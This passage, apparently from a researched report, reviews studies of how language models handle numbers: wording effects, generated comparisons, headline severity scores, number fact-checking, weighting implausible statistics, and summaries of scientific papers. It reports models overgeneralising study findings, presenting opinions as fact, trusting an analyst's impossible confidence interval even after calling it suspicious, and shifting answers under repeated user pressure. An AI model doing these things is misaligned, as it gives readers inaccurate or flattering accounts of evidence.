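The wording of a question seems to matter less when the model has evidence to read. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked questions such as "Is X safe for Y?" or "Is X dangerous for Y?" Answers to opposite questions agreed about the evidence 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the same positive question was asked twice, so most of the disagreement was ordinary variation. The effect of wording grew in longer conversations in which the user kept pressing the same view.

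### Sure things, gambles and reasoning models

Tversky and Kahneman's classic test of gain and loss wording, published in 1981, offers a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used a version of it in November 2026 in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. In one of their four scenarios, an outbreak threatens 600 people. The safe programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the risky one has a 1-in-3 chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. In the loss version, 400 people die for certain under the safe programme.

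The researchers told the six models to answer directly, with a single letter. In some runs, a model could first read up to four cards with more information about the options. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording:

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
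| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, every model behaved much as people typically do, choosing the sure option when the outcomes were worded as gains and gambling more when they were worded as losses. The cards usually reduced the gap between the two wordings, though GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none. But most of the reasons on the cards were against gambling, so a model that read them may have become more cautious without becoming less sensitive to the wording.

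With cards, most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario. The models may have recognised a famous problem or reacted to the mention of deaths. The phrase "200 people are saved for certain" can also be read as leaving the fate of the other 400 open, in which case the two versions do not describe quite the same outcome.

Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, but they cite evidence from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) that such models are largely insensitive to gain and loss wording. That study gave 20 models simple gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually chose the option worth more on average, whether the prompt described gains or losses. Non-reasoning models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were strongly affected by the wording, more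 so than the 360 people who made the same choices. Comparisons between related open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

This is hard to reconcile with the advice experiment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer in about a third of cases. In the smaller conversational test, it did so in 14.1%, the lowest rate of the three models. The most likely explanation is that the gambles had an answer to calculate. When a prompt gives every payoff and probability, a reasoning model can work out which option is worth more, regardless of the wording. A question about whether to accept a job with a 60% chance of working out doesn't include the value of success or failure, so the model has to judge that, and the wording can still influence its judgement.

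## Writing comparisons that make a number understandable

Most people have no feel for large sums of money, much as they have none for small risks. A numerical comparison restates a figure in familiar terms by changing the unit, dividing the figure by a familiar total, or setting it beside a known object. According to Microsoft, its search engine Bing changes the unit when it converts the 137 calories in a scoop of ice cream into about 11 minutes of running, and uses a known object when it says Syria is about as big as Florida.

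Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, use the example of $330 billion. Here are two ways to restate it for an American reader:

- **Per person:** $330 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $970 each.
- **Share of a budget:** $330 billion ÷ $6.6 trillion of yearly federal spending = 5%.

A figure of $970 per person sounds like a lot, since most people would notice a bill that size, while 5% of the budget sounds fairly small. Both describe the same sum, because the whole budget comes to about $19,400 per person and $970 is 5% of that. Neither comparison would be much use if the $330 billion were China's investment in renewable energy, for which Cao and colleagues suggest "about 13% of the Chinese government's yearly expenditures".

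### Do comparisons help readers?

The main evidence that comparisons make numbers easier to understand comes from *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016). It reports three randomised online experiments with over 3,200 people, some of whom read comparisons alongside figures from news articles. The comparisons substantially improved people's ability to recall figures they had read, estimate figures they hadn't, and notice when the researchers had altered one.

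One comparison described the almost 300 million firearms Americans own as about one for every person in the country. This probably helps because readers who forget "300 million" but remember "one each" can work out the total from the population, and would be suspicious of a figure like 30 million or 3 billion.

The Marketing Society's *The power of context* reproduces a less careful example. An article mentioned a storm that left one million people homeless in Honduras, and the comparison put this at about 12% of the population, which implies a population of 8.3 million. The storm was probably Hurricane Mitch in 1998, when Honduras had only a little over 6 million people, which would make the share about 16%.

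*To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) compared the areas and populations of countries with those of US states, and found that the comparisons had benefits lasting up to six weeks. Familiar states and simple multipliers worked best, even when they were somewhat less precise. For example, Pakistan covers 307,373 square miles. Americans found "twice the size of California" easier to grasp than "five times the size of Georgia", even though the first is about 7% too high and the second only about 3% too low.

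Rounding helps too. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022), 1,300 people read news extracts with either exact figures, such as 41,282, or rounded ones, such as 40,000. Those who saw the rounded figures were over 20 percentage points more likely to recall a number within 10% of the exact one. Readers may therefore get a better idea of $330 billion from "about $1,000 per person" than from "$970.59 per person".

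But people can like a comparison without learning much from it. Hullman, Kim and colleagues built tools that compare weights and volumes with familiar objects (*Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-expression Strategies*, 2018). Nguyen and colleagues point out that readers rated these tools as helpful, but that the comparisons did not reliably make their estimates more accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask readers what they prefer.

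### Searching for a formula

Before large language models, a program that wrote comparisons needed a list of facts. Chaganty and Liang (2016), in *How Much is 131 Million Dollars?*, got more out of a short list by multiplying facts together. Their system worked in four steps:

1. It started from 142 facts, each with a value and a unit, such as the cost of an employee ($71,000 per person per year) or the time taken for lunch (30 minutes).
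2. It found combinations whose units cancelled to give the unit required. Dollars per person per year, multiplied by people and by time, gives dollars. The 142 facts produced 1,124 such formulas.
3. It adjusted each formula with a multiplier between 1/100 and 100 to match the figure in the news, then ranked the results with a model trained on people's ratings.
4. A small neural network turned the best formula into a phrase.

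For a footballer's transfer fee of $131 million, this gave "the cost to employ everyone in Texas over a lunch period".

The arithmetic behind that phrase appears to spread salaries over nights and weekends. Employing 27 million Texans at $71,000 each would cost about $1.9 trillion a year, counting everyone, including babies, as an employee. A year contains about 17,500 half-hours, so each would cost $109 million, which is close enough to the transfer fee. But if people work 2,000 hours a year, a half-hour of working time costs about $480 million, more than three times the fee. A program that checks only units cannot find this mistake, because all the units cancel.

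The ranking depended most on whether the individual facts were familiar and whether they made sense together. Similarity between the facts and the news sentence did not improve the ranking, perhaps because so many of the candidate formulas were too strange to be useful in any context.

Chaganty and Liang then tested the whole system on 211 new figures. Five people judged each one, comparing the system's phrase with the single fact closest in size:

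| | Nearest fact useful | Nearest fact not useful |
|---|---|---|
| **System's phrase useful** | 31 | 63 |
| **System's phrase not useful** | 61 | 56 |

Of the 211 figures, the system produced a useful comparison for 94 and the much simpler method for 92. They often succeeded on different figures, so at least one of them was useful for 155. The system's comparisons most often failed because they had nothing to do with the subject. The researchers blamed the short list of facts, which often contained nothing relevant of the right size.

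### A fixed rule against a choice that suits the context

Cao and colleagues used a much longer list and compared three methods for sums of money:

- **A fixed rule.** Divide by the US population, which they took as 325 million, and round to two digits.
- **A crowdsourced list.** People proposed 145 familiar things with known prices. Others rated them and checked the prices, which left 34.
- **A choice based on context.** A program took 4,228 candidates, mostly from Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia. It scored each on how closely it matched the sentence, how familiar it was likely to be (judged from visits to its Wikipedia page) and what kind of thing it was.

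The fixed rule turns every $100 million into "about $0.30 per person", and the crowdsourced list turns it into the cost of a private high-end jet. The third method takes account of the sentence the number appears in. It expressed a $100 million military cut as 0.01% of the military budget, and the salaries of the Cincinnati Reds as 4% of all US baseball salaries.

To test the methods, the researchers asked 62 people to imagine they were writing news articles. For each sentence, participants saw one comparison from each of the three methods and could add one or none. They chose the fixed rule 24% of the time, the context-based method 24%, the crowdsourced list 17% and no comparison 35%.

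Surprisingly, thousands of candidate comparisons and a trained model did no better than dividing the sum by the population. One reason may be that the model was weak: it explained only about 10% of the variation in how helpful people found a comparison. Another may be that the per-person rule works well for very large sums. People chose it more often as the amounts rose from millions towards trillions, which makes sense, since 30 cents per person is hardly more informative than $100 million. The size of the sum did not affect how often people chose the context-based comparisons.

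In a follow-up, people also differed in why they chose a comparison. Some chose one because it fitted the subject, others because the object was familiar or because they could relate the sum to themselves. Offering all three methods therefore satisfied people far more often than offering any one of them. Microsoft has since built comparisons into PowerPoint, and Cao and colleagues report that an online word processor offers comparisons from the fixed rule and the crowdsourced list.

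The experiment measured what writers would add to an article. It did not test whether readers understood the sums better as a result, or whether the comparisons were fair.

### What language models change

A language model can propose almost any object for a comparison, so it doesn't need a list of facts. *Beyond Numbers* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2024) describes AnalogyMate, a design tool that used GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The model suggested objects and their sizes, then reviewed its suggestions, for instance correcting the depth of a swimming pool from 0.2 metres to 2 metres. It made mistakes when it also did the calculations, so the researchers moved those to ordinary code and had the model polish the resulting sentence.

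Sixteen amateur designers each spent 15 minutes on one figure with the tool and 15 minutes on another with web search. They came up with an average of 5 comparisons with the tool and 3.9 without it. Some of the tool's suggestions were wrong. One designer wanted to illustrate a wealth ratio of 900,000 to 1, and the tool suggested comparing the height of the Himalayas with the height of a step. She said the ratio was "not exactly" right. Everest is 8,849 metres high and a typical step about 17 centimetres, so the ratio is roughly 52,000 to 1, which is too small by a factor of 17. She still found the idea helpful, and said that accuracy was sometimes not a major concern for her audience.

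In a second study, 80 people in the United States and Britain saw eight figures with and without a comparison. They rated the versions with comparisons higher for making the data easier to understand, conveying its scale and engaging them. But people were judging their own understanding, and the study didn't test what they had learned. The graphics also differed between the two versions, so the higher ratings may not be due entirely to the words.

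The evidence from 2026 is less direct. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to write science news that readers learn more from. One improvement it illustrates is that the new articles spell out what the numbers imply. Comparisons do something similar, but a few chosen examples can't show how much this contributed to learning.

Sasaki and colleagues found that small models were least reliable at telling which of two objects is larger when the objects were close in size. Good comparisons often involve such objects, so "about as long as" is safer wording than "slightly longer than".

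The strongest current models are unlikely to get the calculation wrong. The size they recall for the object is a greater worry, since even Claude Opus 5 recalled few official statistics about African countries. It would be sensible to have the model propose several objects, look up each one's size in a source, and divide in code. To test whether this helps, researchers would have to repeat something like Barrio and colleagues' tests of recall, estimation and error detection, using comparisons written by current models.

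### Correct comparisons that mislead

Even with the right sizes and correct division, a comparison can leave readers with the wrong idea.

**Writers can pick a denominator for effect.** Suppose a government with a budget of $500 billion cuts $200 million from a school-meals programme that costs $1 billion. A minister can truthfully call this 0.04% of public spending, and an opponent can call it a 20% cut. As with e-scooter injuries, the right total depends on the question. The minister's figure is relevant to the public finances but is almost no help in judging what will happen to school meals. Writers can check their choice by working out the figure the other side would quote. If it leaves a very different impression, the reader probably needs both.

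A comparison can mislead when it sets a flow, which is an amount per period, such as spending per year, against a stock, which is an amount at one moment, such as a person's wealth. Suppose a campaign wants a permanent programme costing $20 billion a year and points out that this is only a fifth of one billionaire's $100 billion fortune. The fortune would pay for the programme for five years, or a little longer with investment returns. If it earned 4% a year and nobody touched the principal, it would cover $4 billion a year, a fifth of the cost. Writing the time period next to every amount, as in "$20 billion per year" and "$100 billion, once", makes the difference clear.

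Cao and colleagues' experiment contains a real case of mismatched periods. One sentence reported a forecast that federal deficits would rise by $194 billion over the coming decade. The suggested comparisons were about 4% of the federal budget in 2020, about $600 per person and about twice the net worth of Bill Gates. The first sets ten years of extra deficits against one year's budget. Spread evenly, the increase is $19.4 billion a year, or about 0.4% of that budget, so a reader who missed the word "decade" would overestimate it tenfold. Similarly, $600 per person is $60 a year. (The 4% implies a budget of about $4.8 trillion, whereas the 5% for $330 billion implied $6.6 trillion. The pandemic pushed actual spending in 2020 far above what the government had planned, which may be why.)

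**A per-person figure for a cost that few people bear.** If a flood does $1.2 billion of uninsured damage in a country of 60 million people, the cost is $20 per person. But if the damage falls on 40,000 households, each loses $30,000 on average. The total should be divided by the number of people or households who pay. If the government compensates the victims out of taxes, $20 per person becomes a reasonable summary, though some taxpayers will contribute much more than others. The comparison about firearms needs similar care, because "one for every person" is an average and many Americans own no gun.

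**The same unit can measure unlike things.** Chaganty and Liang noticed that some of their system's comparisons made a figure seem larger or smaller than they had first thought. One described Turkmenistan's exports of 50 billion cubic metres of gas as the amount of oil that the United States produces in a lifetime. That is about right by volume. But a cubic metre of oil contains roughly a thousand times as much energy as a cubic metre of gas, so the exports contain only about as much energy as a month of American oil production. A writer can catch this problem by asking why the quantity matters. People buy gas and oil mainly for energy, so energy is the better basis for comparison.

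A picture can also mislead readers. Chen and colleagues cite a graphic that shows the 1.3 billion plastic bottles sold each day as a pile half as high as the Eiffel Tower. A pile grows in width as well as height, so a pile of the same shape with ten times as many bottles would be only 2.2 times as high. Readers who judge by height would greatly underestimate the difference.

Some comparisons seem designed to impress more than to explain. When AnalogyMate used an object as a unit of measurement, it allowed only multipliers above 1,000, because a design expert had said that designers often use such comparisons to give a large value more impact. Another graphic that Chen and colleagues collected converts the 75.6 trillion gallons of water added to the ocean each year into 114.4 million Olympic swimming pools. The conversion is correct, but few people can picture a hundred million swimming pools.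 The resulting rise in sea level would be more informative. Spread over the ocean's 361 million square kilometres, the added water, about 286 cubic kilometres, would raise the sea by about 0.8 millimetres a year.

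## Alarming headline figures: correcting them or passing them on

A good comparison can make an alarming figure look ordinary, but only if someone notices that the figure needs one. Language models now often process the news before readers see it, by rating headlines for other software, checking claims, and summarising articles and studies. In each job, a model can correct a figure that is out of proportion or pass it on. Researchers have found models doing both, but have barely measured the effect on readers.

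### Rating how serious the news is

A platform can have a model score headlines, for instance to decide which ones to promote or send to a moderator. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, tested whether such scores depend on the event or on how the headline describes it.

Researchers collected 63,926 Chinese headlines that three news outlets published between January and September 2026. The most common manipulative device was "numerical shock", which they found in 20.7% of headlines. Health news had the largest share of strongly manipulative headlines, at 25.2%.

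They then wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real and half invented, and asked four Chinese models to rate the severity of the event from 1 to 5. In terms of the e-scooter example, a neutral headline might be "E-scooters injured 1,200 people last year", and one with emotional wording and an approximate number might be "E-scooter carnage leaves over a thousand hurt". The table shows how much two kinds of rewording changed the ratings, and how much of the bias disappeared when the model also read the article:

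| Model | Emotional wording, approximate number | Positive wording | Bias removed by the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

If the percentages in the last column apply to the emotional headlines, a bias of about 0.2 to 0.35 points remained with the article included. Supplying the article is therefore an easy and fairly effective remedy, though some systems score headlines rather than articles because headlines are short.

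The emotional headlines changed both the wording and the number, so the models may have reacted to a word like "carnage", to a figure like "over a thousand", or to both. The experiment is therefore not evidence of denominator neglect. The donation game comes closer to showing it, because some models treated a count and the equivalent percentage differently. A cleaner test would keep every word of the headline and add only "in 40 million trips". Zhou and Zhang also give no confidence intervals for these shifts.

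The study also included 29 pairs of real headlines, each with an objective and a manipulative version. The manipulative version raised severity ratings by a smaller amount, 0.19 to 0.54 points, and all four models rated it as more misleading, by 0.59 to 1.32 points. So the models could tell that these headlines were slanted but still rated the events behind them as more severe. Software that uses only the severity score doesn't benefit from the model's ability to detect slant.

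Twenty people also rated some of the headlines and, like the models, found negative wording more misleading. But the reported human comparison does not cover severity, so it is unclear whether people would have shown more or less of that bias than the models.

### Correct numbers in a misleading comparison

A person who suspects a headline can ask a model to check it. The simplest check compares each number with its source, but many misleading claims would pass. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, built a taxonomy of such problems from earlier research and from 700 real texts and charts, including 300 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or only partly true. Three of its categories concern proportion:

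- Missing normalisation means comparing raw counts without adjusting for a relevant total, such as COVID-19 deaths in two countries of very different sizes.
- A denominator mismatch means comparing rates or percentages that have different bases. In the invented example, e-scooters injured 3 people per 100,000 trips and bicycles injured 15 per 100,000 residents. Setting 3 against 15 makes e-scooters look five times safer, although an e-scooter trip was twice as likely to cause an injury.
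- Unequal baselines are a problem when a writer compares changes from very different starting levels. Suppose bicycle injuries rose from 8,100 to 9,000 while e-scooter injuries rose from 600 to 1,200. The increases are 11% and 100%, but bicycles added 900 injuries and e-scooters added 600.

One claim in the collection was that the United States had carried out more COVID-19 tests in eight days than South Korea had in eight weeks. Even if both totals were right, they would not be directly comparable, because the United States has more than six times as many people and the two countries tested in different ways.

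Fu and colleagues did not test any models. They also chose material that was likely to have problems, so their collection can't show how common each problem is in ordinary news. It is more useful as a list of what a checker should look for after confirming the numbers.

### Checking a number against the evidence

Models are fairly good at the simplest check. In *NumPert* (2025), Aarnes and Setty took real claims that fact-checkers had rated true, altered the numbers so that the claims became false, and asked models whether the evidence supported them. The models, all now old, had the evidence in the prompt. This table shows their results without any worked examples:

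| Model | Accepted the true claim | Rejected a number raised by 10% | Rejected a random number of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 86% | 89% |
| o3 | 76% | 85% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 83% | 84% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 72% | 83% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 69% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 57% | 79% |

The first column matters as much as the other two. GPT-5 caught most of the altered numbers, but it also rejected about a quarter of the true claims, so some of its success may come from a general tendency to answer "false". Llama 3.3 70B accepted more of both the true claims and the altered ones than GPT-5 did.

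Missing a 10% change isn't always a failure. In one case, a model treated the difference between $330,000 in a claim and $300,000 in the evidence as minor, as many editors would. Errors of that size rarely affect whether a figure is alarming. Aarnes and Setty illustrate their method by changing revenue of $5 million to "fifty million", but the changes in their test were smaller. They raised numbers by 10%, multiplied them by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, or swapped them for others with the same number of digits. We therefore learn little from the test about tenfold errors, which should be easier to catch.

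Almost every model failed on two stranger alterations. When the researchers replaced the digits with "#" signs, no model rejected more than 26% of the claims, because models often filled in the missing number from the evidence. When they put a minus sign before a percentage, models often treated it as a typo. A human reader might well do the same, so these failures are less worrying than they appear from the scores.

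Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off accepted 83% of true claims with their original numbers, but only 61% with the numbers rounded and "about" added. GPT-5's acceptance rate hardly changed. Rounded numbers are easier to remember, so a checker that rejects them could push writers towards less readable text.

Showing models examples of altered claims made them stricter in general. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B rejected 90% of the numbers raised by 10%, up from 78%, but it also accepted fewer true claims, 71% instead of 86%.

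### Noticing an impossible statistic and using it anyway

When an article quotes a campaign group, a ministry and two academics, a model has to weigh several sources that disagree, which is harder than checking one claim against one document. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models often gave a source extra weight for statistics that could not be right.

They showed each model a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions one source, an analyst, supported an estimate of 49% with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. With a sample of 2,400 customers, the interval should run from about 47% to 51%:

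1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points either way

An interval as narrow as the analyst's would take a sample of more than 10 million.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with what they call the Source Preference Index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model went along with the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. In one printed example, the other sources averaged about 82%, the analyst gave 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52–55%. The midpoint of that range gives a score of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.86. In its reasoning, the model called the tight interval "suspicious" but still decided to give the analyst significant weight.

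That was unusual in one respect, because models usually didn't mention the problem. In the customer scenario, the researchers could read the reasoning of five models, which questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of cases. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time.

When the same six models saw only the analyst's claim and had instructions to review its statistics, each identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. They did much worse on a subtler flaw, a p-value too small for the experiment's design, which no model identified more than 23% of the time. All six also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so someone who asks a model what is wrong with a statistic will get an answer whether or not anything is wrong. This is why Pradhan and Goley counted a success only when the model named the specific flaw.

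The impossible statistics made the analyst more persuasive than the method alone did, adding about 74% as much influence as valid statistics. It can be reasonable to trust an analyst who describes a sound method and then gets the interval wrong, since the mistake might be a typing error, but the impossible statistics should not increase that trust.

The researchers then tried giving the models a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for. The table shows the analyst's influence when the other sources all disagreed:

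| Model | Impossible statistics | With checklist | Valid statistics | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism rather than better judgement, which seems too harsh for some of the models. GPT-5.4's trust in the impossible statistics fell by 0.22 and its trust in the valid ones by only 0.04. A vaguer instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered Claude Opus 4.5's trust in the impossible statistics by 0.24 and in the valid ones by 0.05. But Sonnet lost a lot of trust in valid evidence too, and the checklist made OLMo and Qwen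 trust impossible statistics more. Real users also don't know in advance which flaw to put on the checklist.

A more practical precaution may be to have the model review each source separately before combining them, since it reliably found the flaw when given the claim alone. Pradhan and Goley did not test this, and the model's tendency to criticise valid claims would be a serious obstacle.

### The black plastic spatulas

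The best-known argument for using models to correct alarming figures comes from a study of kitchen utensils. In late 2024, researchers reported that black plastic utensils could expose people to the flame retardant BDE-209 at close to the US safety limit. HuffPost, CNN and the Washington Post covered the findings, according to Popular Science's *Recent panic over black plastic started with a math error*.

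The limit, known as a reference dose, is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. The researchers applied it to an adult weighing 60 kg and made a mistake, which they set out in Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024), in *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*:

| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a 60 kg adult (7,000 × 60) | 42,000 ng a day | 420,000 ng a day |
| Estimated intake from utensils | 34,700 ng a day | 34,700 ng a day |
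| Intake as a share of the limit | 83% | 8% |

The intake stayed the same, but the figure used for the limit was ten times too low. Liu and colleagues had written that the intake "would approach" the limit, and they changed this to say that it is an order of magnitude lower.

They also wrote that the error does not affect the paper's overall conclusion. That is defensible, because the correction doesn't change the part of the paper about whether flame retardants from recycled electronics end up in household goods. Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency banned the chemical in 2021 because of apparent links to cancer and other harm. But most people who threw away a spatula were probably reacting to the comparison with the limit.

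A model could have found this error without any outside information, because the paper gave both the dose and the body weight. According to Scalene (2025), a newsletter about peer review, the business professor Ethan Mollick showed that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, found the error fairly easily when given a specific prompt. Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reports that a model could have spotted it "in seconds".

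Repeating the multiplication would not have caught every weakness in the headline. McGill University explains that the intake estimate came from an experiment in which scientists kept pieces of black plastic in olive oil at 160°C for 15 minutes. People don't usually cook that way, and they don't swallow all the oil in the pan, so the true intake is probably lower still. To notice this, a model would have to ask how the researchers had obtained the 34,700, which takes more judgement than multiplying 7,000 by 60. (The water figure for Cerrillos was a similar case, in that the division was right and one of the inputs was wrong.)

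### What a test in hindsight shows

Mollick's demonstration shows that a model from 2024 could find the error, but not that one would have done so in normal use. Anyone who ran the test already knew that the paper contained a serious mistake, and the prompt told the model to look for one. A journalist who asked a model for a summary in October 2024 might have received one that repeated the wrong comparison. Running the test on today's models would prove even less, because their training data may include the correction.

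A single success also doesn't show how often a model raises false alarms, which matters a great deal if most papers are sound. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) has the best recent figures. It tested 12 models on calculations that medical physicists make, such as how long to run a radiotherapy beam. Each model judged whether a colleague's calculations were right, when half the calculations were correct and half had one planted error each. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors, most of which were large, and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations.

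Those are excellent scores, but half of the calculations were wrong. In a careful clinic perhaps only 1% are, and with such a low base rate many alarms would be false, as in a test for a rare illness. Out of 1,000 calculations, a model with a false alarm rate of 4% would flag nearly all of the 10 wrong ones and about 40 of the right ones, so only about one alarm in five would be real. Even so, checking those 50 takes much less work than checking all 1,000. A model with fewer false alarms would do much better. Nusrat calculates that when the other seven models saw only the colleague's final result, at most 9% of their alarms would be real.

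Knowing the right method also doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it when checking someone else's work. When Nusrat looked at a missing correction for distance, Claude Opus 5.5 made the correction in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of 20 results from a colleague who had left it out. The mistake changes the answer by only a few per cent, so it is much harder to see than a missing zero.

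Whole papers are harder to check than single calculations. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 known errors, and reported that over eight attempts the models of the time rarely found the same errors again. A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 of these papers, all in mathematics or computer science. The model found more than half of the 29 errors in equations and proofs. These tests also used errors that were already known, but they covered many papers and gave no hint about which error to look for, so they are more informative than the single spatula example.

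Older models were poor at spotting numbers that contradict each other within a manuscript. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Pixtral-Large found 36% of such contradictions when it read only the text, and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. Current models have long surpassed both of these open-weight models. A prompt that stressed verification helped Pixtral-Large somewhat.

The spatula error also led volunteers to look for mistakes nobody had noticed. The Black Spatula Project uses models to search scientific papers for errors, and had analysed about 500 papers by early 2025. A second project, YesNoError, had analysed more than 37,000 in two months, but heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reports that most of the errors listed on its website still needed checking.

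According to lennxa, in *ai checks papers for errors*, the Black Spatula system was wrong about an error around 10% of the time. If this means 10% of its alarms were false, the system was remarkably good. If it means the system flagged 10% of sound papers, most of its alarms could have been false. Either way, people have to check the alarms, and finding experts to do this was the project's main bottleneck.

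### Summaries that broaden a finding

Most people who paste a study into a chatbot want a summary rather than a check. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts and 600 summarised full medical articles. The researchers counted a text as "generalised" if its results included at least one of three kinds of statement:

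- A generic, which describes a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the present tense, such as "coffee does not increase" a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, where the original reported that it did not do so in the study.
- A recommendation, such as "doctors should consider" a treatment, where the original only described a result.

By this standard, 20% of the 100 medical abstracts were generalised. The table shows the share of their summaries that were, first with a plain request and then when the prompt also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

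| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made generalised summaries more likely from every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it multiplied the odds of a generalised summary by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people who try not to think of something often think of it more. Alternatively, asking for accuracy may produce longer summaries, which are more likely to contain the one broad sentence needed to count as generalised.

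Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds by 76%. The researchers also recommend telling models to report results in the past tense, which would almost by definition remove one of the three kinds of statement.

The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in four systems' summaries of the medical articles as in summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. Press officers might have done worse than these experts, since they have more reason to make a study sound important.

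These ratios are easy to exaggerate. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times as likely", but odds grow much faster than probabilities when an outcome is common. For Llama 3.3 70B, Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 39, while the share of generalised texts rose from 20% to 89%, or about four and a half times, which is still a large increase.

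### Broader is not the same as bigger

Overgeneralising a finding is a different fault from exaggerating a number, and Peters and Chin-Yee measured only the first. Suppose a paper reports that in one trial, a drug lowered the risk of a stroke from 4 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Here are three possible summaries:

1. "The drug prevents strokes."
2. "In this trial, the drug lowered the risk of a stroke by 25%."
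3. "In this trial, the drug lowered the risk of a stroke from 40 to 30 in 1,000."

Only the first would count as generalised. The second leaves out the absolute risk and the third is wrong by a factor of ten, but both stay in the past tense and describe one trial. The study therefore can't show how often models inflate numbers. It is relevant to proportion mainly because the most common change removed the quantity from a statement, leaving readers no number to put in proportion.

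The researchers also did not judge whether each broader claim was justified, as such claims sometimes are. For example, "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a generic, and few people would insist on putting it in the past tense.

All ten models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated this coding on the current flagship models. Tests of somewhat newer systems used other methods. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM in the summer of 2025, using questions about up to 300 documents on the proposed US ban of TikTok. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained unsupported statements. The models rarely misstated numbers. More often they added interpretations that were not in the documents or presented somebody's opinion as fact. This can matter for headline figures, because "campaigners estimate that 10,000 people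 were harmed" deserves more caution than "10,000 people were harmed".

Summaries of clinical trials may be more prone to numerical errors, perhaps because they contain so many figures. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 summaries from 1 to 3, where 3 means fully faithful. They averaged 2.29 for factual accuracy and 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. The researchers take the accuracy score to mean that numerical results were often imprecise or wrong, but one annotator and 51 summaries are weak evidence. Neither study shows whether the errors tended to make results look larger, which amplification would require.

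### What happens to readers

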